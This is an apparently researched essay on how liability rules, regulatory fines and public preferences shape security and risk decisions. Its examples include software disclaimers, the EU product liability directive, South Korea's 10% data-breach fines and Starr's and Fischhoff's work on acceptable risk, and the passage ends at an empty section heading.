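The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson brought this way of thinking into computer security in 2001 with *Why Information Security is Hard*, which argues that a system is likely to fail when the party able to protect it is not the one who suffers if protection fails. His best-known example is cash-machine fraud, which was worse where the burden of proof fell on customers than where it fell on banks. He also describes medical payment systems that insurers pay for, which fail to protect patients' privacy whenever it conflicts with the insurers' wish for information. Another example is what Anderson calls "liability dumping" in digital signature laws, which moved the risk of forgery from the bank that built the system to the person whose name was on the signature.

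The party best placed to prevent an attack may not be an obvious one. In early 2000, attackers took over large numbers of private computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. According to Anderson, the economist Hal Varian observed that people might happily pay $100 to protect their own computer but would hardly pay $1 to stop it from attacking Amazon. Varian proposed charging the operators of the networks the traffic came from, because they could press their users to install protection or include it in the subscription.

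Apart from the bank comparison, these examples are illustrations. They make it plausible that moving a loss to another party would change behaviour, but they do not measure how much.

### Software makers and their disclaimers

The least-cost avoider is easy to identify when a widely used program has a flaw. Suppose the maker could remove the flaw for $500,000, while 20,000 business customers would each have to spend $1,000 to work around it. The workarounds would cost $20 million in total, 40 times as much as the fix. Yet software makers have long disclaimed responsibility for such losses in their licence terms, and Moore writes that they have defended this by arguing that liability would discourage innovation.

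A disclaimer would do little harm if buyers understood what they were giving up. According to Shavell, customers who know a product's risks perfectly will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives its maker enough reason to improve it without any liability. Software buyers know far less than that. Anderson compares them to people buying used cars who cannot tell a good car from a bad one and so refuse to pay extra for quality. He adds that the first product to gain a large following often takes the whole market, which rewards makers for selling early and fixing flaws later. Many of the people a flaw hurts also never saw the licence, such as the shop's customers, who did not agree to the terms of the company that wrote its database software.

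American law has left victims to bear most of these losses. Sales (2013), in *Regulating Cyber-Security*, found that the threat of damages, which disciplines other manufacturers, was "almost entirely absent" from computer security. In its 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, the White House asked Congress for a law to stop powerful software makers from disclaiming all liability by contract. In January 2024, Moore still described liability as not widely adopted in software or security.

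By contrast, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. Its definition of a product includes AI systems and software, whether the software is built into a device, sold separately or used over the internet (Pliauskaite, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, 2024). The directive's preamble treats software and AI developers as manufacturers (DataGuidance, *EU*, 2024). Manufacturers cannot escape this liability through a contract with the injured person.

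The directive came into force in December 2024, but member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers only products that reach the market after that date. Individuals can claim only for death, injury, damaged property, and private data that a defect has destroyed or corrupted. A patient injured by faulty dosing software could therefore sue its maker, but the shop's customers could not use the directive just because a thief had copied their details. The injured person must also show that the product was defective, so courts will still have to decide how much safety people were entitled to expect.

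Negligence law requires software makers to take the precautions that are worth their cost, not to write perfect software. Opponents of software liability are right that nobody can write a large program without flaws, and Anderson himself argues that an attacker needs to find only one flaw that a much better-funded defender has missed. But Moore describes a worthwhile precaution that many makers have neglected. Programming languages that prevent a common class of memory errors have existed for decades, yet companies still write new products in C, which does not prevent them. Moore also reports the fears that liability would keep small firms out of the market and discourage volunteers who write open-source software. He finds the second unconvincing, since open-source code is already exposed to liability when a company puts it in a product that liability rules cover.

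The argument about innovation has lately moved to AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI. A Green member answered the objection about innovation by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

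A better objection to putting the whole loss on the maker is that the maker has to write a software repair but the customer has to install it. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that the idea of a least-cost avoider assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone. If the maker paid for every breach, a customer who left a repair uninstalled for a year would bear none of the loss. Courts can deal with this by reducing or refusing compensation to careless victims, much as Hand left the barge owner with a third of the loss.

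### Where liability works badly

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, an analysis that he published in a journal the following year, identifies four things that determine whether liability or regulation will control a risk better:

- **Knowledge.** Liability has the advantage if the firm understands the risk better than a regulator does.
- **Ability to pay.** Liability loses its force if the harm could exceed the firm's assets.
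- **The chance of a lawsuit.** Liability also loses its force if victims are unlikely to sue.
- **Administrative cost.** Lawsuits arise only after harm, whereas a regulator has to supervise firms that never cause any.

Shavell concludes that liability suits the typical accident between private parties, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules. Computer security falls between the two, because the firm usually knows its own systems best, which favours liability, but its victims often have trouble suing.

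One reason is that causation is hard to prove. A customer who finds a fraudulent loan in her name may have given the same details to 30 companies, several of which have had breaches. If victims can trace only a quarter of the losses that the online shop causes, the shop expects to pay $750,000 after a breach instead of $3 million. Under strict liability, its best budget then falls from $400,000 to $271,000.

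Shavell proposes dividing the damages by the chance that the firm will have to pay. If a quarter of the losses lead to a successful claim, each successful claimant would receive four times their loss, and the shop would again expect to pay $3 million. But the court would need a fair estimate of that chance, and few firms or victims could supply one. The EU directive instead lets courts presume that the defect caused the damage in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

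Many losses are also too small to sue over. If the shop's $3 million is spread across 300,000 customers, each loses $10, and none of them will hire a lawyer. Shavell illustrates how wasteful this can be with a firm that could prevent an otherwise certain harm by spending a hundredth of the victim's loss. If that loss is less than the cost of a lawsuit, the victim won't sue and the firm does nothing. A credible threat to sue would have made the firm prevent the harm, and no lawsuit would have been needed.

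Group lawsuits are the usual answer, because 300,000 customers can share one set of lawyers, which makes the threat of a suit credible. They are still expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system as a whole costs a dollar or more to administer for every dollar that reaches a victim. For small, scattered losses the objection is strong. Liability is a very expensive way to hand out $10 payments, so the case for it has to rest on the breaches it deters.

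Larger awards cannot solve the problem of a firm too poor to pay them. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, and so take too little care and too many risks. They may not choose to buy full insurance, because seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses they would otherwise escape. Shavell also imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. The same concern arises with AI developers.

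A negligence rule handles this problem better than strict liability does. Suppose the online shop would have only $750,000 left to pay its customers after absorbing its own losses from a breach. Under strict liability, it would again spend just $271,000 on security. Under negligence, it would owe customers nothing if it spent $400,000, for an expected total cost of $600,000. Spending less and risking a lawsuit would bring that total to at least about $642,000, so the shop still meets the standard. The advantage disappears if the shop would have less than about $450,000 left, because falling short of the standard would then cost it less than meeting it.

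Governments can require firms to hold minimum assets or insurance before they start a risky activity. They can also extend liability to a richer party with some control over the firm, such as a parent company. Compulsory insurance brings back the problem that insurers struggle to judge a client's security, and a high asset requirement would shut out small firms that might have been careful. Neither measure is enough for harms that no company or insurer could cover.

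The remaining objection is that firms cannot know what "reasonable security" means until a judge rules after a breach that they lacked it. The Hand test requires the same estimates of probability and loss that security managers struggle to produce, and a court makes them knowing that the attack succeeded. A small difference in spending can also change a firm's liability sharply, since it might owe its customers for all their losses if it spent $399,000 on security and nothing if it spent $400,000.

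This uncertainty can push firms to spend too much. If the shop thought a court was equally likely to set the standard at $400,000 or $500,000, it would spend $500,000 to be safe. That would raise the combined cost to the shop and its customers only slightly, from $900,000 to about $917,000. A vague standard does more damage if it convinces a firm that no realistic budget would satisfy a court, or deters it from offering a useful product at all. Strict liability would avoid the argument over standards, but even careful firms would have to pay for every successful attack.

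Another solution is to settle the standard in advance. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) argues that it is generally best to use both liability and regulation. Neither reduces risk properly by itself, since regulators know too little and some firms escape lawsuits or cannot pay. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer propose a way to combine them for activities whose benefits to society exceed the firm's own profits. A firm that complied with safety standards would be immune from lawsuits in some situations and face smaller penalties in others. If the online shop could win full immunity by meeting a standard that cost $300,000, it would spend exactly that and leave its customers with a 12.5% chance of a breach. A reduced penalty would give it some reason to spend more.

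## The case for regulators setting the level and fining those who miss it

A regulator can set a standard before anyone is hurt, check whether firms meet it, and fine those that fall short, even if no victim could prove a loss in court. The economic argument for this power starts from the same externality as the argument for liability.

CNIL's *Cybersecurity Economics and the Benefits of GDPR* (2025) applies this argument to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. CNIL, the French authority that enforces the law, is partly arguing for its own powers. The paper describes several groups that bear losses the firm can ignore. Customers who suffer fraud often cannot tell which company leaked their details, so the company keeps their business. Other firms suffer when an infection spreads, as the WannaCry program did in 2017 at a cost of several billion dollars.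 A company without backups is more willing to pay a ransom, which encourages criminals to charge later victims more. Even careful competitors can lose, because a small breach lowers customers' trust in the whole industry. Competitors gain only after a large breach, when enough customers switch to them.

Good security, by contrast, also protects firms that did not pay for it. CNIL compares this to vaccination, where unvaccinated people still benefit from other people's immunity.

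### Shared systems and free riders

The damage from free riding depends on how the firms' efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses city walls to illustrate three cases. Under "total effort", safety depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when all the citizens build one wall. Under "weakest link", it depends on the smallest contribution, because attackers will climb the wall at its lowest point. Under "best shot", the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

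Suppose ten online shops share a payment system, and each would lose $2 million if someone broke into it. Under total effort, their combined spending lowers the chance of a break-in just as the single shop's spending did earlier. Each shop is willing to add money only until the total reaches $216,000, no matter who paid it. The total would stay at $216,000 even with a hundred shops. But the ten stand to lose $20 million between them, so the best total is $900,000, which would cut the chance of a break-in from 15.8% to 5%. The average cost per shop, including expected losses, would fall from $338,000 to $190,000, though any one shop would do better still by letting the other nine pay.

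If the shops differ, the one that gains most from each dollar of effort pays for everything, though Varian points out that another shop might be able to do the work for less. The best-shot case leads to the same free riding. For example, when shops search for flaws in a program they all use, the most thorough search protects every shop.

In the weakest-link case, an attacker can enter the payment system through any of the ten shops, so security depends only on the lowest budget. If the shops are identical, each has reason to spend $216,000 if the others do, which is also the best level for the group. They could settle at a lower level if each expected the others to spend little. A published standard would help by giving each shop a level to expect from the others.

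If one of the ten shops would lose only $500,000 in a break-in, it spends $58,000 on security. The other nine spend the same, because anything more would be wasted, and the chance of a break-in is 31.6%. The best level for the group is $204,000 each, which lowers the chance to 16.4%. Spending that much would save the nine about $158,000 each but cost the tenth about $70,000, so the tenth will refuse unless somebody pays or compels it.

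Under total effort, Varian proposes that the least-cost avoider pay a penalty equal to the harm to everyone else. Under weakest link, all the firms have to act, so strict liability does not generally work and he recommends a negligence rule. Varian has a court in mind, but a regulator can set the standard of care for a whole industry in advance. He also sees a risk that very generous damages could tempt people to seek an injury, which a fine avoids.

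### How far short firms might fall

CNIL shows how large the gap can be with figures from the version of Gordon and Loeb's model that includes outside losses. The firm would lose €400,000 in a breach and spends €60,000 to prevent one. The last column adds the chance of a breach, calculated with the function used for the online shop, which fits CNIL's figures if the firm starts with a vulnerability of 64%. The chance is 40% when the firm spends €60,000.

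| Harm to others, as a share of the firm's own loss | Best spending for society | Firm's shortfall | Chance of a breach at the best spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €60,000 | 0% | 40% |
| 20% | €75,000 | 20% | 36.5% |
| 100% | €126,000 | 52% | 28.3% |
| 200% | €177,000 | 66% | 23.1% |

CNIL concludes that companies probably spend between 20% and 66% less than they should. The support for that range is weak, because the lower end rests on CNIL's judgement that harm to others is unlikely to be less than a fifth of the firm's own loss, and the upper end is just the last value in the table. Even the lower figure may be too high for some breaches, since Romanosky points out that most people whose data leaks suffer no identifiable harm. The calculation does show that if harm to others is large, the shortfall is too, but CNIL admits that nobody has the data to measure it properly.

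### What a fine does to the budget

A fine adds to the loss a firm expects from a breach. If a regulator fined the online shop $2 million after every breach, the shop would plan for a loss of $4 million instead of $2 million. Its best budget would rise from $216,000 to $347,000, and the chance of a breach would fall from 15.8% to 11.2%.

Regulators do not catch or punish every breach, so the firm responds to the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The table shows the effect of both.

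| Fine | Expected penalty per breach | Security spending | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $216,000 | 15.8% |
| $2 million after one breach in four | $500,000 | $254,000 | 14.1% |
| $2 million after every breach | $2 million | $347,000 | 11.2% |
| $3 million after every breach | $3 million | $400,000 | 10% |
| $12 million after one breach in four | $3 million | $400,000 | 10% |
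| $20 million after every breach | $20 million | $949,000 | 4.8% |

If the expected penalty for a breach is $3 million, equal to the customers' loss, the shop sets the same $400,000 budget as it would under strict liability. To produce that expected penalty, a regulator that punishes one breach in four would have to fine the shop $12 million, which it may not have.

A fine can also be too large. If a $20 million fine were certain to be imposed, security spending plus the expected losses of the shop and its customers would total about $1.19 million a year. The total would be $1.01 million with no fine and $900,000 with the best security budget.

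These figures assume that the regulator fines every breach it catches, however careful the shop was. A much smaller fine is enough if, as under negligence, it applies only to firms that miss a standard. If the standard is the $400,000 programme, and a shop that misses it is certain to be fined after a breach, a fine of just over $450,000 would persuade the shop to comply.

Inspectors can fine a firm for missing the standard without waiting for a breach. Ignoring the standard saves the shop about $68,000 a year, so if inspectors check one shop in five each year, a fine of about $340,000 would cancel the saving. The approach depends on the regulator choosing a sensible standard and being able to tell whether a firm meets it.

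### Rules that name the measure and duties that leave it open

A prescriptive rule requires a specific measure, such as encrypting stored card numbers or giving each device its own password. Firms know in advance what they must do, and an inspector can check it quickly. But the rule will be unnecessary for some firms and too weak for others, and attackers can read it. It also stays in force until someone rewrites it, even if the threat has changed.

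Article 32 of the GDPR requires any organisation that handles personal data to provide a level of security "appropriate to the risk". The organisation must consider the state of the art, the cost of measures, the kind of data it holds, and how likely and severe the harm to people could be. The article gives encryption, the ability to restore data and regular testing as examples of measures to use where appropriate. The organisation chooses its measures, but a regulator may later decide that they were inadequate.

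Article 32 concerns the risk to the people whose data the organisation holds, so the online shop cannot defend its $216,000 budget by showing that it minimised its own costs. As with British safety law, the firm makes the first judgement but must use a test that someone else wrote. It also faces the same uncertainty as it would under a negligence standard.

Legislators can combine a general standard with a specific rule. A 2018 California law requires makers of connected devices to include "reasonable" security features, which is vague by itself. For devices that people log in to from outside the local network, the law also specifies that a unique password for each device, or a requirement to set a new one before first use, counts as reasonable.

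Two newer European laws also mix general duties with more specific ones. The NIS2 directive requires operators of important services, such as energy, transport and health, to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and lists areas those measures must cover, including backups and the security of suppliers. The Cyber Resilience Act bars makers of hardware and software from selling products with known exploitable flaws and requires them to supply security updates. Most of its duties take effect in December 2027.

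### Maximum fines

The GDPR caps fines for failing the security duty in Article 32 at 2% of revenue, half the 4% maximum that comparisons of privacy law usually cite. The 4% ceiling applies to violations of the law's basic principles or of people's rights over their data. But one of those principles also requires appropriate security, so a regulator can sometimes pursue the same lapse under the higher ceiling.

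The table compares these laws with South Korea's new rules. Each European limit is the fixed sum or the percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The Korean figures assume that all of the company's revenue is relevant to the violation.

| Law and duty | Maximum fine | Company with €80 million revenue | Company with €10 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, security (Article 32) | €10 million or 2% | €10 million | €200 million |
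| GDPR, basic principles | €20 million or 4% | €20 million | €400 million |
| NIS2, "essential" operators | €10 million or 2% | €10 million | €200 million |
| NIS2, "important" operators | €7 million or 1.4% | €7 million | €140 million |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main security duties | €15 million or 2.5% | €15 million | €250 million |
| South Korea, ordinary cases | 3% | €2.4 million | €300 million |
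| South Korea, grave cases | 10% | €8 million | €1 billion |

South Korea's maximum fine of 10% of revenue is by far the highest for a large company. For a company with revenue below €100 million, the GDPR's fixed maximum of €10 million is higher and could be ruinous. But regulators must keep fines proportionate, so the maximum is a poor guide to what a small firm would pay.

NIS2 sets only the lowest maximum fine that member states may adopt, and each state must pass its own law before its regulators can fine anyone under the directive. Ireland had not passed its law by August 2026, nearly two years after the deadline, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026).

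### South Korea's 10% fines

South Korea raised its ceiling on fines after breaches at companies that much of the population uses. In August 2025 the Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, fined the mobile carrier SK Telecom a record 134.8 billion won over a major leak. Three months later Coupang, the largest online retailer, reported a breach. Prokerala's *Coupang fined record $410 million over huge data breach, unauthorised data collection* (2026) reports that the regulator concluded the breach had exposed the names, phone numbers and delivery details of about 37.5 million people, including 4.3 million non-members.

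The regulator blamed basic failures at Coupang, including "poor management of authentication signing keys and lax access controls", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *S Korea hits Coupang with record fine over e-commerce data leak*. A signing key is a secret code that a system uses to mark a login as genuine, so a thief who has it can pose as a legitimate user. In another 2025 breach, intruders used unauthorised base stations to get into the wireless network of a second carrier, KT. That breach affected more than 16,000 users, according to The Korea Times' *KT fined $37.4 mil. over data leak via illegal base stations* (2026).

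The National Assembly passed the new law on 12 February 2026, and it took effect on 11 September. Chambers' *PIPA Amendment Passes National Assembly Plenary Session* (2026) lists the three situations in which the regulator can impose a fine of up to 10% of revenue:

1. A company commits another violation, through intent or gross negligence, within three years of an earlier fine.
2. A violation through intent or gross negligence affects at least 10 million people.
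3. A breach results from the company's failure to obey a corrective order.

The old ceiling of 3% still applies to other violations. The regulator excludes revenue unrelated to the violation and uses the previous year's figure or the average of the last three years, whichever is higher. Asia Business Daily's *Up to 10% of Sales as Fines for Major Data Breaches* explains that neither change applies to earlier breaches, including those at Coupang and KT. The regulator fined Coupang 423.6 billion won for its breach under the old rules, and Coupang indicated it would go to court.

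The regulator calculates a base amount from the seriousness of the violation and the scale of the damage, then adjusts it. Financial News' *Severe Fine of 10% of Total Revenue for Leaks* (2026) gives the new surcharges for repeat violations as 20%, 40% and 80%, compared with a previous maximum of 30%. A company that reports late and does nothing to limit the damage can pay up to 30% more.

The law also makes the chief executive ultimately responsible for protecting personal data. Larger companies need their board's approval to appoint or dismiss a privacy officer, and from July 2027 they must obtain a security certificate that used to be voluntary.

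The regulator can also cut the base amount by up to 40% for a company that had already invested in protecting personal data. It considers the company's staff, its management system, any measures beyond the legal minimum, and the size and continuity of its data protection budget. The discount does not apply to intentional or grossly negligent violations. Companies facing a 10% fine therefore generally cannot use it (김, 2026, *"개인정보 유출땐 큰 일"...과징금 10% 시대*).

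Whether such a discount improves security depends on how hard it is to earn. Suppose the online shop faces a $2 million fine for each breach, and the discount reduces this to $1.2 million. If the shop had to spend $400,000 on security to qualify, it would do so, and the chance of a breach would fall from 11.2% to 10%. But if it could qualify with $30,000 of extra record-keeping, it would take the discount and cut its security budget from $347,000 to $300,000, because a breach would cost it less. The chance of a breach would then rise to 12.5%.

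### How companies have responded so far

The first signs come mainly from banks. 도 (2026), in *개보법 개정안 시행 첫 주, 은행권 대응 '분주'*, surveyed four of them in the law's first week. Hana and Woori had changed their internal rules to give the board control over appointing the privacy officer. KB Kookmin was doing the same and had improved its monitoring for misuse of customer data. Shinhan had hired privacy staff, raised its budget and bought more liability insurance, which only moves part of the cost of a leak to someone else. It had also narrowed branch employees' access to records, which could prevent a leak.

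South Korea's three mobile carriers were already increasing their spending on information security before the law took effect. They spent 367.6 billion won in 2025, 22.1% more than the year before, according to *통신 3사, 작년 정보보호에 3676억원 투자* (박, 2026). SK Telecom's spending rose by 53.7% in the year of its leak and record fine. The theory of fines predicts such a rise, but a company with angry customers and systems to repair would probably spend more even without a fine.

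Lotte Card, a credit card company that also had a large breach in 2025, put only 9.8% of its technology spending into security that year, 박 (2026) reports in *롯데카드, 해킹사태 겪어도 정보보호 투자 비중 '10% 미만'*. None of these figures can show the effect of the 10% ceiling. The regulator has promised a guidance period until the end of 2027 to help companies adjust.

Strict rules in one country may change a multinational company's security in others, an effect the fine calculation leaves out. Scott Neve, whose firm advises smaller businesses on compliance, says in TechTarget's *South Korea's 10% data breach fines raise global compliance challenges* (2026) that "It's rarely 'we'll invest more because the fine is bigger.'" In his experience, a company that has to prove compliance in the strictest country ends up applying that country's standard everywhere, because running separate systems costs more. If he is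 right, a Korean fine could improve security for customers in countries whose legislators did not act, but it could also impose the costs of Korean rules on people who had no vote on them.

The ceiling matters less if the regulator cannot keep up with its cases. Korean organisations reported 2,383 cyber incidents in 2025, 26.3% more than in 2024, and reports rose another 19.5% in the first half of 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *[ET톡] 사이버 침해사고 대응할 정부 역량 키워야*, which argues that the government needs more capacity to investigate. If the chance of a fine fell from 50% to 15%, raising the ceiling from 3% to 10% would not increase the expected penalty. Investigators also depend on companies' cooperation, and The Korea Herald's *Penalties for obstructing personal data breach probes, stronger sanctions for collusion* (2026) describes a bill that would penalise companies for obstructing an inquiry.

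### What the critics say

Critics of regulation argue that officials know less about security than the firms they supervise. In 2010 Florêncio and Herley compared the password rules of 75 organisations. Government bodies demanded far more complicated passwords than Amazon or PayPal, although the companies had more accounts and more money to protect. The companies relied on other measures, such as fraud detection and locking accounts after repeated failures, because customers who cannot log in do not buy anything. Officials lost nothing when a login failed, so they had little reason to look for a less irritating method.

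A regulator's mistakes can also reduce security. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense wrote demanding criteria for the computer products it bought. Manufacturers built products that met them, but these cost so much that government agencies bought cheaper, less secure ones. Officials may lean towards strictness because the public blames them for breaches they failed to prevent but rarely notices useful products that never reached the market. The same complaint appears in the dispute over Britain's nuclear limits.

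Another worry is capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. European data protection authorities have added hundreds of pages of guidance to the GDPR, and a large company can spread the cost of reading them over far more customers than a start-up can. Some large technology companies that once opposed privacy laws now support them, and critics suspect they want to burden smaller competitors. This is evidence of a motive more than of capture itself, and a company might also support a single law because it is tired of dealing with many. The concern is strongest where incumbents help write detailed rules around products they already sell.

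The complaint about paperwork has better support. Kwon and Johnson studied 250 American healthcare organisations and found no relationship between self-reported compliance with the rules and the number of breaches. Organisations that avoided breaches had invested in measures the rules didn't cover. Self-reported compliance is a crude measure, but it is often what a regulator sees.

South Korea's discount could encourage the same behaviour. In November 2026, an official from the regulator told companies that they must document three years of budgets, staffing and checks to receive it (최, 2026, *개보위 "예산·인력·점검 투자 입증시 과징금 최대 40% 감경"*). The official added that general security spending not directly connected to personal data was unlikely to count. A company might therefore get more credit for a well-documented privacy audit than for a system that detects intruders anywhere on its network, even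 if the detection system would have stopped the theft. But the regulator also looks for extra encryption and practice drills, and without records it would have to take the company's word for them.

Korean critics also object that fines go to the government and not to the victims. In *A ‘10% hacking fine’ that benefits only the government* (Kim, 2026), a professor of information security at Korea University says that state intervention has gone too far and that courts should settle the matter through damages, since higher fines do nothing for the victims. This is a fair complaint about compensation, but it has less bearing on deterrence, because a company has the same reason to prevent a breach whether it would pay the government or its customers, and the small, scattered losses in most breaches seldom reach a court. The Korean regulator's plan of May 2026 also proposed to help victims by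 placing the burden of proof in compensation claims on the company.

The size of the fines is also disputed. *Coupang's record privacy fine sparks proportionality debate, investment concerns* (Lee, 2026) describes the argument over Coupang's total penalty, which was more than four times SK Telecom's. A law professor at Gachon University told 김 that the regulator should weigh many factors, not just the number of leaked records. Under the 10 million threshold, for example, a grossly negligent company that leaks the medical histories of 9 million people for the first time faces a ceiling of 3%, while one that leaks 10 million email addresses faces 10%. But the threshold does give a company with slightly more than 10 million records a good reason to delete some old ones.

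The critics' argument that regulators know too little is strongest against rules that prescribe specific security measures. It is weaker against a duty like Article 32, which lets the firm use what it knows and requires the regulator to recognise only clear failures, such as Coupang's handling of its keys. A regulator also sees incidents at many firms, including ones that competitors would never discuss with each other, so it can learn things that no single firm knows. But it needs staff who can interpret those incidents. A Korean bank official complained that the government recruits AI experts from private companies but does too little to recruit working security specialists.

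## The case for letting the people at risk set the limit

Even a regulator with plenty of skilled staff could set a limit that the people living with the risk would refuse. An engineer can estimate how often the hospital's pumps will deliver a fatal dose, but whether faster treatment justifies one death in 10,000 years depends on what people value. Patients arguably have a better claim to decide that than the hospital, a judge or an inspector, because they are the ones who would die. It is hard to find out what limit they would accept. Some researchers have tried to infer it from how people behave, and others have asked them.

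### The risks people already run

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, argued that society had already reached acceptable balances between benefit and harm through trial, error and correction. If so, accident records should show where the balance lies. Starr compared the risk of death with the benefit for mining jobs and for activities such as driving, flying and using electricity. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote his three main findings:

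- The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
- The acceptable risk rose roughly with the third power of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry eight times the risk.
- The risk of dying from disease seemed to be a psychological yardstick for other risks. As more people took up driving, for example, its risk fell and then levelled off near the death rate from disease.

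Otway and Cohen then fitted new curves to Starr's own data and got different powers.

| Data | Risk rises with | Risk accepted if the benefit doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's rule | Third power of benefit | 8 times as much |
| Voluntary activities, refitted | 1.8th power | 3.5 times as much |
| Involuntary activities, refitted | About the sixth power | About 64 times as much |
| Mining, counting only pay for danger | First power | Twice as much |

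The involuntary curve is based on three points, because Starr had no benefit figure for natural hazards, the fourth, and placed it arbitrarily. The two refitted curves also cross, so the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks depends on where one measures it. Otway and Cohen accept that people care about control and being able to avoid a risk, but they call any fixed ratio based on these data speculative.

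The benefit figures are just as fragile. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person by estimating how much the American economy would shrink without it. Otway and Cohen calculated about $100 from the utilities' economic output. Under Starr's cube rule, a tenfold difference in benefit means a thousandfold difference in acceptable risk, as large as the gap he found between voluntary and involuntary risks. Starr attached caveats to his results, but other writers often quoted the results as laws of behaviour.

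Better data would not solve every problem with this method. Accident records show how many people died, but not how dangerous they thought the activity was when they chose it. Past choices also depended on the alternatives available at the time. More Americans may have started driving because they could afford a car, since incomes rose about fourfold while participation in driving rose about sevenfold.

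### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues directly asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to say how much risk from each would be acceptable. The members generally thought current risks were too high. They also saw little systematic relationship between those risks and the benefits, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's idea that society had already balanced the two.

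The members did agree with Starr that a greater benefit can justify a greater risk, and they accepted more risk from activities they considered more beneficial. Members of one organisation do not represent a whole country, so the particular levels they chose carry little weight. But the survey shows that people can live with a risk every day and still think it is too high.

The survey also covered nine characteristics of each risk, such as whether people took it voluntarily. *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, 1994) summarises the findings of this and later studies. People want more safety from technologies that are unfamiliar, that they dread, or that they think scientists understand poorly, and they expect a larger benefit from a risk that someone else imposes on them.

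People disagree about whether regulators should follow these preferences. Dread makes people's lives worse, which is a reason to hold a technology that causes it to a stricter standard, but a company is arguably not responsible for how people feel about its product. Extra caution about poorly understood risks would encourage research and leave a margin for unpleasant surprises, though it might discourage useful inventions. The case for caution seems stronger for poorly understood risks than for dreaded ones, because the estimate of a poorly understood risk could be badly wrong.

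### Tolerating a risk and consenting to it

Fischhoff points out that HSE's word "tolerable" describes a risk that people accept until a better trade-off is available. People may tolerate a risk because they do not know about it or cannot afford to escape it. Fischhoff imagines a factory that meets a limit on the risk to anyone living at its boundary, where two neighbours run the same risk. One is a middle-aged employee who chose to run it, taking a cheap house near the gate to avoid a tiring commute. The other is a child who had no choice, because the family could not afford to move when the factory arrived.

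The online shop's customers are more like the child than they seem. They keep buying, but the shop has never told them that it accepts a 15.8% chance of a breach, and they cannot compare that figure with its competitors'. Their purchases show that they like the shop's prices but give very little evidence of whether they accept its security.

Fischhoff proposes a demanding test of fairness, under which a technology's risk is acceptable only if the benefits outweigh the risks for every member of society. Cost-benefit analysis requires only that total benefits exceed total harm. Suppose a landfill saves 10,000 households £50 a year each, and costs 100 households beside it £2,000 a year each in illness and worry. The benefits come to £500,000 and the harm to £200,000, so the analysis would approve the landfill. A referendum could also approve it, by a hundred to one.

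Some economists would defend the decision because the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. Fischhoff answers that people who expect to lose repeatedly have good reason to want compensation every time. Here, if the other households paid each neighbour slightly more than £2,000, it would cost them about £20 each and they would still be £30 better off. His test would therefore protect the minority without stopping the project.

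The test is harder to pass when the people at risk get nothing from the activity. The Coupang breach, for example, exposed the details of non-members as well as customers. Non-members who had never benefited from Coupang had no purchase or discount to offset even a small risk. To pass the test, the company would have to compensate them, delete their details or protect those details so well that the remaining risk was negligible. Compensation for a risk of death has to be given in advance to everyone who runs the risk, because the person who dies cannot collect it.

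### Three ways to decide

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced these questions when it tried to set safety goals for reactors. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a guide prepared for the commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) compare three ways of deciding: professional judgement, precedent (which they call "bootstrapping") and formal analysis. They judge each against seven criteria. A good method should cover the whole problem, be logically sound, work in practice, be open to evaluation by outsiders, be politically acceptable, fit existing institutions and help people learn from experience.

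Professional judgement lets technical experts devise the answer, as British nuclear inspectors do when they rely on established good practice. According to the guide, even the best experts may not fully understand a new and complicated hazard, and their training can narrow their view. Other people may know things the experts do not. For example, a nurse who has watched colleagues dismiss dose alarms on busy nights knows something about the hospital's risk that the pump's designer may have missed.

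Arguing from precedent means using past decisions to guide new ones. Starr's method is one example, and Britain's nuclear bands, with their comparisons to everyday risks, are another. Because a poor decision sets a poor precedent, Fischhoff and colleagues recommend improving those decisions, for instance by reforming product liability and telling workers and consumers more about the risks they run.

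Formal analysis, such as Gordon and Loeb's formula or the Hand test, uses a model to calculate the best choice. It makes assumptions easier to inspect, but somebody still has to choose them. For example, the same formula nearly doubles the online shop's best budget if the analyst counts customers' losses as well as the shop's. For this reason, Fischhoff and colleagues reject the search for an "objective method" and regard the definition of the problem as the controlling factor in many decisions.

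The guide concludes that none of the three methods reliably finds the most acceptable option. Each covers some parts of the problem, leaves out others and tends to favour particular interests, so choosing a method is itself a political decision. No single number can express acceptable risk for a whole society, because what people should accept depends on the alternatives. They have little reason to accept a one-in-a-million risk if a safer product costs the same. The guide recommends combining methods, repeating an analysis after critics have seen it, and involving the public and its representatives.

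### A jury instead of a referendum

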